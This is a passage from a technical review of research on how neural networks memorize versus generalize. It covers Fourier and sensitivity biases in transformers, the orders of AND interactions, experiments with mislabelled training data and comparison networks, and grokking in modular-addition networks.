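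One test uses strings of 15 bits, each written as +1 or −1. The correct answer is the product of two of the bits, *x*₀*x*₁, and no training string has both equal to −1. On the remaining strings, *x*₀ + *x*₁ − 1 gives the same answers and has degree one instead of two. A transformer trained on these data learned a function very close to *x*₀ + *x*₁ − 1.

Abbe and colleagues prove the prediction for a few simple types of network. One proof covers the random features model, a network with one hidden layer in which training adjusts only the output weights. In a typical hidden unit's output, the parity of *k* of the *d* input bits has a squared coefficient of about 1/*d*^*k*, so the network needs large output weights to use that parity, with squares that sum to order *d*^*k*. Training that starts from zero weights finds the smallest output weights that fit the training data. It therefore uses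 a high-degree pattern only if no combination of lower-degree patterns fits.

*Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* reports a similar order of events in the AND basis. The researchers trained a five-layer network to reproduce a single AND interaction among ten binary features. The network usually learned a low-order target directly. With a high-order target, it first learned low-order interactions, then higher-order ones, and later removed the low-order ones. The paper gives this indirect path as one reason why high-order interactions generalize badly. However, the experiment shows only that high-order interactions are harder to learn, because the training data contained all 1,024 possible inputs and left no new cases for testing generalization.

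Other researchers have studied *sensitivity*. The sensitivity of a function at one input is the number of bits that would change the output if someone flipped them, and the average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use a standard identity that connects it to the Fourier spectrum. For outputs of +1 and −1,

average sensitivity = Σ_*T* |*T*| · *F*(*T*)²

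so it is the average degree, with each coefficient counted by its weight. Nine-bit parity has an average sensitivity of 9, a random table about 4.5 and a majority vote about 2.5.

Hahn and Rofin explain why transformers avoid sensitive functions. A transformer combines information from different positions by taking weighted averages, so in a long input a single bit tends to change the result only slightly. For one bit to decide the answer, the network has to magnify tiny differences, which it can do with layer normalization, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network. But the magnification is fragile. They prove that if the function's average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length, even tiny random changes to the weights substantially change the outputs on long inputs. Such solutions are isolated among the possible weight settings and hard to reach by training.

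They also trained transformers on random functions of ten bits, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. Across all inputs, the learned functions had lower average sensitivity than the true ones, and it was lower still when the transformers had trained on fewer examples.

Transformers favor low-sensitivity functions even before training. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, found that transformers with random weights mostly computed functions of low sensitivity, more so than LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input step by step. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, show that this is not simply because low-sensitivity functions are more common. A random Boolean function on long strings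 has about a 63% chance of having at least one input with sensitivity zero. They prove that for a transformer with random weights, the chance is 100% once the strings are long enough.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also provide some of the most direct evidence that networks fit exceptions to a rule only after learning the rule. They trained transformers on 40-bit strings labeled with the parity of four of the bits, except that 5% to 20% of the labels were wrong. The networks learned the rule perfectly without fitting the wrong labels, and in some runs began to fit them after much more training.

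### How far the low-degree preference helps

A network that prefers low-degree functions can learn the wrong one. In the test with two bits, the correct answer for the unseen strings is (−1)(−1) = 1, while the learned sum gives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3. The sum fits all the training data but is wrong on every unseen string. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure with noisy inputs. They flipped some input bits at random during training but kept the correct labels. For random functions of a few bits, transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on equally noisy data but typically failed on clean inputs. The best guess from noisy bits is often a simpler function than the true one, and the transformers learned that simpler function.

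The preference also depends on the network. Abbe and colleagues found it weaker in two other standard architectures and with very large learning rates. Their main experiments used transformers in which each position can draw on the whole input. They also tried causal attention, which lets each position draw only on earlier ones, as in most language models. When they also removed the usual position markers, the preference sometimes disappeared. In one case, the target was *x*₀*x*₁ and *x*₀ was always +1 during training, so *x*₁ alone would have fitted the training data. The network learned 0.45*x*₁ + 0.55*x*₀*x*₁ on average. With the markers restored, the coefficient of the unnecessary product fell to 0.17. For most other positions of the two bits, it was close to zero with or without the markers.

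A bigger problem for judging memorization is that all these results concern Fourier degree or sensitivity, while the proposal concerns the order of AND interactions. These measures can differ widely, as the majority vote shows. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that transformers learn the majority vote well and even generalize to inputs longer than those in training. Yet for nine features, all its AND interactions have order five or higher. By the conversion formula, a Fourier coefficient of degree nine contributes 2^9 = 512 times its size to the ninth-order AND interaction, so a coefficient of only 0.01 adds 5.12. A network can therefore have nearly all its Fourier weight at low degrees and still have strong high-order AND interactions.

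Storing a single case also barely changes average sensitivity. Changing a function's answer on one string of *n* bits affects the sensitivity only at that string and its *n* neighbours, so the average changes by at most 2*n*/2^*n*. The nine-feature lookup with one stored input has an average sensitivity of about 0.04, the lowest of the five functions in the table. A bias toward low sensitivity therefore does not prevent a network from storing isolated exceptions.

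Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. A table that stored these 1,000 answers and gave one fixed answer to every other string would have an average sensitivity below one ten-millionth. The transformers' sensitivity rose measurably as they fitted the labels, so they must have learned functions that vary across a large part of the input space. This agrees with the earlier evidence from corrupted additions that networks do not store wrong answers the way a table does. It also weakens the argument that storage must appear as an interaction among all the features, because that argument assumes that storing an answer changes the output only at that exact input.

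It is uncertain how much of this theory applies to large language models. Hahn and Rofin's theorem covers transformers without causal attention, in the limit of very long inputs. The theorem by Kövér and colleagues also covers only sufficiently long inputs, and it rules out even the function that copies the first bit, which transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers converged to lower sensitivity than LSTMs on bit strings, but did not find this on two collections of film reviews. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that average sensitivity is a poor measure of simplicity for language models, partly because it is hard to extend to inputs other than bits. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of transformers, including the sensitivity theory, with experiments, and no single theory explained the results. Pretrained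 language models also behaved differently from small transformers trained from scratch.

### Noise grows with the order

Another argument for the proposal is based directly on AND interactions. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* derives that high-order interactions are less stable when the input varies slightly. In a simplified case, an AND interaction among *m* features is a product of *m* numbers, each equal to 1 plus a small independent random error with mean zero and variance *d*. The product has a mean of 1 and a variance of (1 + *d*)^*m* − 1. With *d* = 0.1, the variance is 0.10 for one feature, 0.77 for six and 1.59 for ten.

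The theorem shows the same roughly exponential growth for more complicated products. An actual interaction is a weighted sum of such products, and the weights depend on the network. If the weights became much smaller at higher orders, the growth could disappear. The researchers therefore also measured the growth in several trained networks. When they added random noise to the inputs, the variance of the interactions rose roughly exponentially with their order. In another test, they changed inputs in ways designed to mislead the network. The higher the order of a strong interaction, the more likely it was to switch between supporting an answer and opposing it.

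An interaction that changes sign after a slight change to the input is unlikely to help with new inputs, so these results support the claim that high-order interactions generalize poorly. But the same pattern can arise without memorization.

Suppose that each measured output contains an independent error with variance *s*². The AND formula adds and subtracts 2^|*S*| outputs, and independent errors do not cancel when we subtract them. Their variances add up:

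variance of *I*(*S*) = 2^|*S*| · *s*²

The error variance of an interaction is 2*s*² at order one, 64*s*² at order six and 1,024*s*² at order ten. The typical error at order six is therefore 8 times as large as the error in a single output, and at order ten it is 32 times as large.

This can swamp the real effects. If a network only adds up ten positive single-feature effects with a total strength of 1, and the typical error in each output is 0.01, the errors alone would produce interactions with a total strength of more than 50, about 60% of it at orders six to ten. These interactions would have nothing to do with stored cases, but they would differ between two networks trained on the same task, change sign when the input changes, and look different on training and test data. Researchers have used these same signs to argue that high-order interactions do not generalize. For instance, Zhang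 and colleagues found that six-feature effects recur less often in a second network than single-feature ones, and noise alone could produce that pattern.

The "error" here means the network's erratic reactions to masked inputs, which may look like nothing in the training data, and accidental differences between training runs. It isn't measurement noise, since a trained network normally gives the same output each time it receives the same input. These errors are probably not fully independent, because two versions of a photograph that differ in one patch look much alike. Any error they share cancels in the subtraction.

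The sparsity of measured interactions also limits how large the independent errors can be. In the networks that *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* examined, 80% to 95% of the interactions were almost zero. Independent errors of 1% of the total effect would typically make interactions of orders four to six 4% to 8% of it, so the errors in those networks were probably smaller or largely shared. Noise may still account for many of the weaker high-order interactions, but it is unlikely to explain the few strongest ones.

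Measuring how fast the variance grows with each added feature, at several levels of input noise, could help to separate the two explanations. If the output errors are independent, the variance doubles with every added feature, however noisy the input is. In the simplified version of the theorem, each added feature multiplies the mean square by 1 + *d*, where *d* depends on the amount of input noise. When *d* is 0.01, the variance grows almost linearly, from 0.01 at order one to 0.10 at order ten.

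It would not settle whether a network has memorized anything, though. In both bases, independent errors have the same expected spectrum as a table of random answers, because each is a list of unrelated numbers. A network that fits random labels may also react more erratically to masked inputs. Its high-order interactions would then grow stronger with memorization, even if none of them corresponded to a stored case. To find out whether memorization is responsible, researchers have to vary how much the network memorizes and keep everything else the same, for example by training the same network with correct and with wrong labels.

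## Experiments on networks trained to overfit

Researchers can make a network memorize more by mislabeling more of its training data, because the network can only fit wrong labels by storing them. If the proposal is right, the network's high-order interactions should then grow stronger.

### Wrong labels

*Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* tested three kinds of image network (AlexNet, ResNet-20 and VGG-11) trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% wrong labels. For each order, the researchers averaged the absolute strength of the AND interactions over the training images. To compare networks with different output ranges, they divided this average by the typical difference between a network's output for a complete image and its output for a fully masked one.

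High-order interactions were usually stronger in the networks trained on more wrong labels. The researchers also compared each network's single-feature effects after each pass over the data with those in the finished network. The two sets usually took longer to become similar when more labels were wrong.

High-order strength rose with memorization on average, but wrong labels may also raise it in other ways. They may make the network less confident, which shrinks the output range that the strength is divided by and so inflates the strength at every order. They may also make the network's output change more erratically when inputs are masked, which by itself strengthens high-order interactions. And because the average covers all training images, it doesn't show whether the extra strength is on the mislabelled ones.

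*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* avoids most of these problems by comparing images within one network. The researchers mislabelled only 0.17% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. After training, they compared the interactions on 100 mislabelled images with those on 100 images with their original labels. The interactions on the mislabelled images were of much higher order, which can't be due to a difference between networks because both groups passed through the same one. This is probably the best evidence that high-order interactions are related to memorizing the labels of individual images.

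A wrong label is unusual to memorize because it contradicts what the network has learned from other images. If most of a mislabelled frog is hidden, the visible patches still look like a frog. The network should switch to "truck" only when enough patches are visible to identify that particular photograph, so the effects that reverse its answer almost have to involve many patches. Memorizing an odd-looking chair with its correct label, or an exam question with its correct answer, requires no such reversal. A network might store these with low-order effects, like the painter's birth year in the earlier example. Researchers could test this by repeating the comparison with correctly labelled images that have high memorization scores, such as the atypical ones in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*.

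The measured orders also depend on how the researchers chose the features. For CIFAR-10, they divided an early layer of the network into 64 patches, drew ten at random from the central 36 to mask, and left the others visible. Suppose recognizing a stored photograph takes 18 of the central patches. On average, five of these will be among the ten drawn, so the effect appears as an interaction of order five. A medium-order interaction in these experiments may therefore depend on a large part of the picture.

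### Interactions that carry over to new data

The claim that high-order interactions generalize poorly was first based on a comparison of training and test images within one network. For each class and each set of features, *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* averaged the interaction over the training images and over the test images. For all sets of a given order, it then divided the sum of the smaller averages by the sum of the larger ones. The ratio is 1 if the two averages agree for every set. Two averages with opposite signs count as no overlap.

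This similarity was usually lower for higher-order interactions, both in image networks and in networks for tables of census and television data. Later papers from the same group found the same decline in other image networks and in BERT-Tiny, a small language model that classified film reviews.

The decline might appear between any two groups of images, even if the network was trained on both. A car's windscreen can be in different patches of different photographs, and six parts of a car are less likely to line up across photographs than one part is. This would make high-order averages less stable than low-order ones. Comparing two random halves of the training images would measure this effect. Only a larger drop between training images and other images would be evidence that high-order interactions depend on whether the network was trained on the image.

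In *Towards the Three-Phase Dynamics of Generalization Power of a DNN*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) themselves say that two of the earlier experiments behind the claim "lack sufficient rigor": the one with wrong labels and the one that showed high-order interactions are sensitive to input noise. Neither experiment checks whether a particular interaction generalizes.

Their own test uses a comparison network trained only on the test set. They give both networks the same input and calculate the interactions in each. An interaction in the original network counts as generalizable if it is also strong in the comparison network and has the same sign. This takes much less computation than searching for the interaction in many test inputs, especially for text.

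He and colleagues applied the test to image networks trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, and on photographs of birds. They also tested several language models that classified film reviews. In most cases, a smaller share of the high-order effects carried over. (Their list of models includes one with 1.7 billion weights and one with 8 billion, although their conclusion says that they did not evaluate any model above 1 billion.)

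Zhang and colleagues got their transfer figures from a similar test that used the same rule about signs. They ran it on two VGG-16 networks, each trained on half of the Tiny-ImageNet training set.

| Effects in the first network | Share that the comparison network also has |
|---|---|
| Order one | more than 70% |
| Order six | 32.75% |
| All positive effects | 42.7% |
| All negative effects | 31.6% |

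These are shares of total strength, not of the number of interactions. A positive effect raises the score for the correct class, and a negative one lowers it.

The share of the effect that generalizes drops sharply from order one to order six, but about a third of the sixth-order effect still generalizes. Up to 30% of the single-feature effect also fails to generalize, even though single-feature effects are supposed to be the most general kind.

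More than half of all the positive effect was missing from the comparison network, and memorization is unlikely to explain all of that. Two networks can differ for several other reasons:

- They start from different random weights, and even networks trained for the same task share only some of their strong interactions, as Li and Zhang found.
- A useful pattern may be common in one half of the data and rare in the other. Only one network will then learn it, even if it works well on new images.
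- An interaction may be just above the threshold in one network and just below it in the other. If high-order interactions are individually weaker, this will affect them more.
- The mixture of AND and OR terms is not unique, so separate fits can make two networks look more different than they are.

The noise described in the previous section could also lower the figure for high orders. A third network, trained on the same half as the first but from a different random start, would help to separate these causes. If it shared only 35% of the first network's sixth-order effect, almost none of the drop would be due to the training examples.

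The test can also make the opposite error and count interactions as generalizable when they are not. If both halves of the data contain near-copies of the same photograph, both networks may memorize it, and the test will count the interactions behind the memorized answer as generalizable. It will also count interactions behind a shortcut, such as recognizing cows by the grass in their pictures, if the shortcut works in both halves.

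He and colleagues discuss the related problem of how many comparison networks to use. One network may not learn every pattern the test data support, so they also tried several, and counted an interaction as generalizable if any of them shared it. But this makes accidental matches more likely. If an interaction had a 10% chance of matching each network by accident, it would have a 65% chance of matching at least one of ten. They conclude there is no clear boundary between generalizable and non-generalizable interactions.

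Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University produced both versions of this test and most of the other experiments on interactions and overfitting. The papers usually use about ten features, similar thresholds and the same kind of fitting procedure. With these choices, the results have been repeated across many networks and datasets, but they would be more convincing if other groups found the same with different choices.

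### Changes during training

*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* followed networks from their random starting weights until they overfit, over 512 passes through the training data. The networks classified images, text and three-dimensional shapes. The researchers describe the following sequence.

1. Before training, most of the interaction strength is at medium orders.
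2. In the first phase, medium- and high-order interactions fade and low-order ones grow.
3. In the second phase, the network learns interactions of gradually increasing order.

The researchers call the starting pattern a spindle. Random interactions of about equal strength would produce it, because there are more medium-sized sets of input features than small or large ones.

They set the start of the second phase at the point where the gap between training loss and test loss began to widen. The *loss* is the quantity that training reduces, and it is large when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. Their report that the second phase begins when the gap starts to widen is therefore true by definition. Their finding is that most networks had almost only low-order interactions just before this point and gained higher-order ones after it.

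The researchers point out that test accuracy still rises in the second phase. The network learns useful and overfitted patterns at the same time, so a rise in the average order doesn't mean that it has stopped learning rules.

He et al. divide the later part of training into a second and a third phase. In the second, the network learns low-order and higher-order interactions together, and the test loss keeps falling, though more slowly than the training loss. In the third, it learns almost only high-order interactions. Few of these also appear in the comparison network, and the test loss stays flat or rises. He et al. suggest that developers could use the shift from the second phase to the third to decide when to stop training. Developers with held-back data can already watch the test loss, so the method would mainly be useful if it gave an earlier or clearer warning of overfitting.

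The VGG-16 network of Zhang and colleagues shows a similar pattern. After 8 passes over the data, most of its interaction strength was at orders one and two. Medium- and high-order interactions grew later, as the network overfitted. They measured this on 200 validation images, which the network had not trained on, so it can't have memorized the answers to them. The growth of high-order interactions therefore seems to reflect a change in how the network responds to images in general, perhaps including side effects of what it stored about its training images. This growth is a plausible sign that a network has overfitted, but it is doubtful evidence that the network has memorized the answer to a particular image.

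### Why low orders come first

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical explanation of the second phase in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*. They consider one input and treat the interactions in the fully trained network as the target that training approaches. They assume that the weights still contain noise earlier in training. An AND pattern should be fully active when all its features are visible and inactive otherwise, but the noise adds a random error to its activation.

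The variance of the error is 2^|*S*| · *σ*² for a set *S*, so it doubles with every added feature, as in the previous section. The noise level *σ*² falls as training continues. Ren and colleagues then calculate which interaction strengths *w_S* would fit the finished network's outputs best in spite of the errors. Averaged over the errors, the quantity to minimize is

average over *T* of (*y_T* − Σ_{*S* ⊆ *T*} *w_S*)² + *σ*² · Σ_*S* 2^|*S*| · *w_S*²

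where *y_T* is the finished network's output when the features in *T* are visible. The first term measures how badly the interactions fit these outputs. The second is a penalty on strong interactions, and it doubles with each order.

An interaction of order *k* is active in only one of every 2^*k* masked versions, so it contributes little to the fit, while its penalty is large. If it is the only interaction, its best strength is its final strength divided by 1 + 4^*k* · *σ*².

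| Noise level *σ*² | Order one | Order three | Order five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% of final strength | 61% | 9% |
| 0.0001 | nearly 100% | 99% | 91% |

As the noise falls, the fifth-order interaction grows from 9% to 91% of its final strength, while the single-feature effect hardly changes. In the full problem, all the interactions jointly fit the outputs, and low-order ones can partly compensate for missing high-order ones. This is consistent with the earlier experiment on ten binary features, in which a network first learned a high-order target as a mixture of low-order interactions.

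Ren and colleagues compared the calculated spectra with those of real networks at different points in training and found a good match. However, they chose the noise level at each point to give the best match, and they took the final interactions from the fully trained network. They also assumed that the errors of different patterns are independent. The calculation thus explains why low-order interactions appear before high-order ones, but not why a network ends up with the high-order ones it has.

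The calculation also does not depend on whether the target is a stored answer or a rule. If a task depends on five features jointly, the network will also learn the correct fifth-order interaction late. Late learning is therefore weak evidence of memorization. He and colleagues acknowledge that the reason for their three phases of generalization is unproven, and that only experiments support the link between high order and poor generalization.

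### Two shapes of spectrum

*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more specific pattern, in which the strength of generalizable interactions decreases steadily with order, while that of non-generalizable interactions has a spindle-shaped distribution, concentrated at medium orders. On this view, a network that overfits mainly gains medium-order interactions, and very high-order interactions remain rare.

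They tested this in two ways. First, they compared networks before and after overfitting and found that the changes in interaction strength formed a spindle shape. Second, they added what they call non-generalizable representations to well-trained networks, either by adding random noise to the weights or by slightly altering the images to mislead the network. The changes in the interactions again formed a spindle, which was larger when the noise or alterations were stronger.

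The second test shows that disturbing a network with random noise in its weights produces medium-order interactions, as simple counting also predicts, but this noise is not a stored training case. The similar shape during overfitting may mean that the network is storing cases, or that its response to masked inputs is becoming less regular. Stored answers could also produce a spindle if each answer depended on about half of a picture and the researchers sampled only ten of the picture's patches.

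Cheng and colleagues then divide a network's spectrum into the two shapes by fitting four adjustable numbers. As they added more noise, the spindle grew and the decreasing part changed little. The fit estimates how much of each kind of interaction a network contains, but this estimate depends on the assumption that the two kinds have these shapes. The fit uses no information about which interactions carry over to new data.

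### Removing interactions that do not carry over

If non-generalizable interactions cause overfitting, removing them should reduce the gap between training and test loss. The network's output is the sum of its interactions, so He et al. tested this by subtracting the interactions that the comparison network did not share and calculating the loss from the remaining output. They did not change the network itself.

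The gap between training and test loss became much smaller because the training loss rose while the test loss barely changed. He and colleagues conclude that non-generalizable interactions directly cause overfitting.

As an invented example, suppose that the log odds of the correct answer are 4 for a typical training image and 1 for a typical test image, which give losses of 0.02 and 0.31. On the training image, the interactions that the comparison network does not share add 2.5 to the log odds. On the test image, the positive and negative ones cancel out. Removing all these unshared interactions lowers the training image's log odds to 1.5 and raises its loss to 0.20, but leaves the test image's loss at 0.31. The gap between training and test loss falls from 0.30 to 0.11.

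The removed interactions seem to have helped on the training images but made little overall difference on the test images, where the loss stayed nearly constant. Removing interactions at random would probably have lowered the scores on the test images too.

But the choice of comparison network makes a smaller gap likely. That network was trained on the test images instead of the training images. For a training image, the method therefore keeps only the effects that also appear in a network that wasn't trained on that image. The score from these effects should resemble the score for an unfamiliar image, whatever the orders of the interactions. The result supports using a comparison network to find effects that depend on the training data, but it doesn't show that they can be identified from the order of interactions alone.

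Researchers could test the role of interaction order by removing equal amounts of low-order and high-order effect without using a comparison network. If removing the high-order effect raised the training loss but did not change the test loss, order would be informative on its own.

### Pushing networks towards chosen orders

Most of these experiments change how much a network overfits and then measure the orders. In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) instead train networks to favor certain orders. They define "order" differently, however. They always measure the interaction between two features, and the order is the number of *other* features visible at the time.

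For features *i* and *j* and a set *S* of other visible features, the joint effect is

Δ*v*(*i*, *j*, *S*) = *v*(*S* and both) − *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S* and *j*) + *v*(*S*)

The interaction of order *m* is the average of this quantity over all sets *S* of *m* features.

The order of an interaction in this sense therefore describes the context, not the interaction. The table shows how AND interactions that include both *i* and *j* contribute to the average when there are ten features.

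| AND interaction that includes the pair | 0 others visible | 4 others visible | 6 others visible | 8 others visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two features only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Six features | 0% | 1% | 21% | 100% |
| All ten features | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A plain two-feature interaction contributes fully at every order, including the highest, so a strong high-order interaction in this sense may come entirely from low-order AND interactions.

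Deng and colleagues found a U-shaped spectrum in many kinds of network, with strong interactions in small and nearly complete contexts and weak ones in between. They call the dip the interaction bottleneck. They explain that there are far more possible contexts of medium size, so the training signals from different contexts vary more and partly cancel. The U shape appeared within about ten passes over the data and remained until the end of training. Strong high-order interactions, in the sense of interactions in nearly complete contexts, are therefore normal and not a sign of overfitting.

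To strengthen or weaken interactions of chosen orders, the training method compares the network's average scores for a smaller and a larger visible part of the image. It multiplies the smaller part's score by the ratio of the two sizes and subtracts the result from the larger part's score. If each feature contributed to the score independently, this difference would be a constant, so anything beyond that constant comes from interactions. One additional training goal requires the network to classify images from the difference, which strengthens the chosen orders. Another makes the difference useless for classification, which weakens them. The control is approximate because the difference also includes interactions in contexts smaller than the chosen range.

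Networks that favored low-order interactions generalized better and were harder to mislead with small changes to the input, but they fit the training data less well. Networks that favored high-order interactions fit the training data well but generalized worse, and those that favored medium-order interactions fell in between.

This experiment is the closest to a causal test, and its result agrees with the proposal. But the additional goals also train the network on partly masked images, and learning to classify an image from a few patches may improve generalization for reasons other than the orders of the interactions. A network that fits its training data poorly also tends to have a smaller gap between training and test scores. The result doesn't directly apply to the AND interactions in the other experiments, because they are defined differently.

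### Which inputs acquire high-order interactions

An average over many inputs can hide large differences between them. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* reports that only some inputs, which it calls confusing samples, acquire many high-order interactions during overfitting, while the spectra of the others hardly change.

The high-order interactions on these inputs mostly cancel each other. For example, positive effects might add up to +10 and negative ones to −9, leaving a net effect of +1. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* proposes such cancellation as a second sign of poor generalization, in addition to high order. However, the majority vote in the previous section is a simple rule, and it also has large high-order terms that mostly cancel.

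The confusing samples partly overlapped with the difficult ones, which the researchers identified as the images with the highest average loss during training. Most of the difficult images had many high-order interactions that cancelled each other out, but some had only a few interactions of any kind, so the network had too little evidence to classify them confidently. The network classified some confusing samples correctly and with high confidence, because they also had many low-order interactions that did not cancel.

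The researchers then calculated the average order of each input's interactions, weighted by strength, and classed inputs with a high average as confusing samples. Two networks with similar accuracy but different starting weights usually had completely different confusing samples.

The weights in the first layers had the most influence on which samples were confusing. In one experiment, pairs of ResNet-56 networks had the same early layers but were trained on separate sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their confusing samples were more alike than those of two networks that had different early layers but were trained on the same images. Sharing just the first layer was enough to give two networks similar confusing samples.

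This is hard to reconcile with the idea that high-order interactions indicate memorized answers. If they did, swapping all the training images should change which inputs have high-order interactions at least as much as swapping the early layers does. The researchers also identified the confusing samples among test images, whose answers the networks could not have memorized, so a high average order on an input does not imply that the network was trained on it.

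The masking method may account for part of the result. For images, the researchers masked patches of the network's internal features rather than of the picture. Two networks with the same early layers produce the same features at that point, so masking removes the same information from both. Repeating the experiment with masked pixels would show how much this matters.

### From averages to single answers

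These studies report average spectra, similarities between groups of inputs, and shares of total strength, but not error rates for deciding whether a single answer is memorized. The comparison of 100 mislabelled images with 100 others comes closest, since only a threshold on the average order is missing. Counting the images in each group that fall on the wrong side of it would give the error rates.

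Even a good threshold could be of little use when memorized answers are rare. Suppose it flags 90% of the mislabelled images and 10% of the correctly labelled ones. In a training set of 60,000 images with 0.17% wrong labels, it would flag about 92 mislabelled images and 5,990 correctly labelled ones, so only 1.5% of the flagged images would be mislabelled.

Cheng and colleagues write that their findings describe only a general trend. They can't guarantee that any particular interaction in the decreasing part of the spectrum generalizes, or that any particular one in the spindle does not. A network's answer depends on many interactions of both kinds, so classifying the answer as memorized or generalized still needs its own test.

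## Experiments on small networks that memorize first and generalize later

Some small networks memorize their training data first and only much later begin to answer new cases correctly, without receiving any new data. Researchers now call this delayed improvement *grokking*. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, reported it in networks trained on small, artificially generated datasets. Accuracy on unseen cases rose from chance to perfect, in some runs well after the network had fitted all its training cases. Networks with smaller training sets had to train longer to generalize.

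Grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and later generalizes, is a good test for any measure of memorization. The network answers every training case correctly before and after the change, but at first it relies on having seen those cases, and later a rule also produces the answers. A measure that detects memorization should therefore change even though training accuracy stays at 100%. Researchers also know the rule, since they generated the data from it, and in many of these tasks they can run the network on every possible input.

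Most of these experiments use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step unless the training data keep it large. This gradually favors solutions that need smaller weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking with images, text and molecules, so it isn't limited to arithmetic. The cause of grokking remains disputed. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Leon (2026) reviews explanations based on weight decay, delayed learning of useful features and competition between parts of a network, and finds that none covers all the cases.

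### Addition on a circle

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon fitted these pairs, but its accuracy on the others stayed low until about 10,000 passes over the data, when it rose to nearly 100%. The researchers then worked out how the trained network adds.

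The network adds numbers by adding angles. On a dial with ten positions, each step is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Their sum is 432 degrees, or one full turn plus 72 degrees. That lands on position 2, the last digit of 7 + 5 = 12. The network uses dials with 113 positions. On a dial of *frequency k*, each step is *k*/113 of a full turn.

The network represents an angle by its sine and cosine. With *w* = 2π*k*/113, it combines the two numbers *a* and *b* using the standard identities

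cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

For every possible answer *c*, it then computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 if *c* is the correct sum and smaller otherwise.

On a single dial, the correct answer scores 1 and the next best answer scores cos(2π/113) = 0.998. The network used five dials, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added their scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because no wrong answer scores close to 1 on every dial.

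A sum of these five cosine waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the outputs with this sum, the loss on test pairs fell. Removing the sines and cosines of the five frequencies from the last hidden layer raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

Each useful term multiplies a wave in *a* by a wave in *b*, so it is an interaction between the two inputs, whatever its frequency. Recalling a stored pair also requires both inputs. As with the digit pairs at the start, the order of the interactions therefore can't show whether this network has memorized its answers, but the number of waves might.

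### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues reasoned that the rule uses a few frequencies, while memorized answers should be spread over all of them. They tested this by writing the outputs for all pairs as a sum of waves in *a* and *b* and removing some. The *restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies and the constant remain, and it is low if the rule alone is enough to give the right answers. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs without those five frequencies, and it is low if the network can answer them without the rule.

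Suppose a plain lookup table gives the correct sum a score of 1 for a random 30% of pairs, and every other score is 0. Only about 3% of the table's Fourier weight would be in the five key frequencies, so removing them would hardly affect the stored answers.

The researchers computed both losses on copies of the network saved during training and found three phases.

| Phase | Passes over the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
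|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

In the middle phase, the training and test losses were flat, yet the network relied less and less on stored answers for the training pairs. The rule was largely in place before the test score improved, which happened only when weight decay removed the remaining stored answers that had been interfering with the answers to new pairs. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same phases in a network that learned to combine permutations of five objects.

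During circuit formation, the test score stays flat and the network fails nearly every new case, although it already contains most of the rule. Poor results on new cases therefore do not prove that a network has only memorized.

These measures might drift in any network that trains for a long time, so Yang (2026), in *Where Grokking Happens*, included controls. Yang trained 12 networks to add modulo 47 and matched each with a control that had the same starting weights but fewer training pairs. All 12 memorized first and then generalized, after a median delay of 3,725 steps, while none of the controls generalized. Yang also removed selected waves from an early layer before and after the networks generalized. The damage from removing them grew by 2.79 bits per example on new pairs and by 1.09 bits on training pairs. The networks had come to use these waves for training pairs too, but less than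 for new pairs.

As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, researchers typically derive measures such as restricted and excluded loss from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the network. Nanda and colleagues needed the five frequencies before they could compute either loss, and a different network may use other frequencies. Researchers can therefore use these measures to trace how a known rule developed, but not to find out whether a network they don't yet understand has learned a rule.

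### What a memorizing network has already learned

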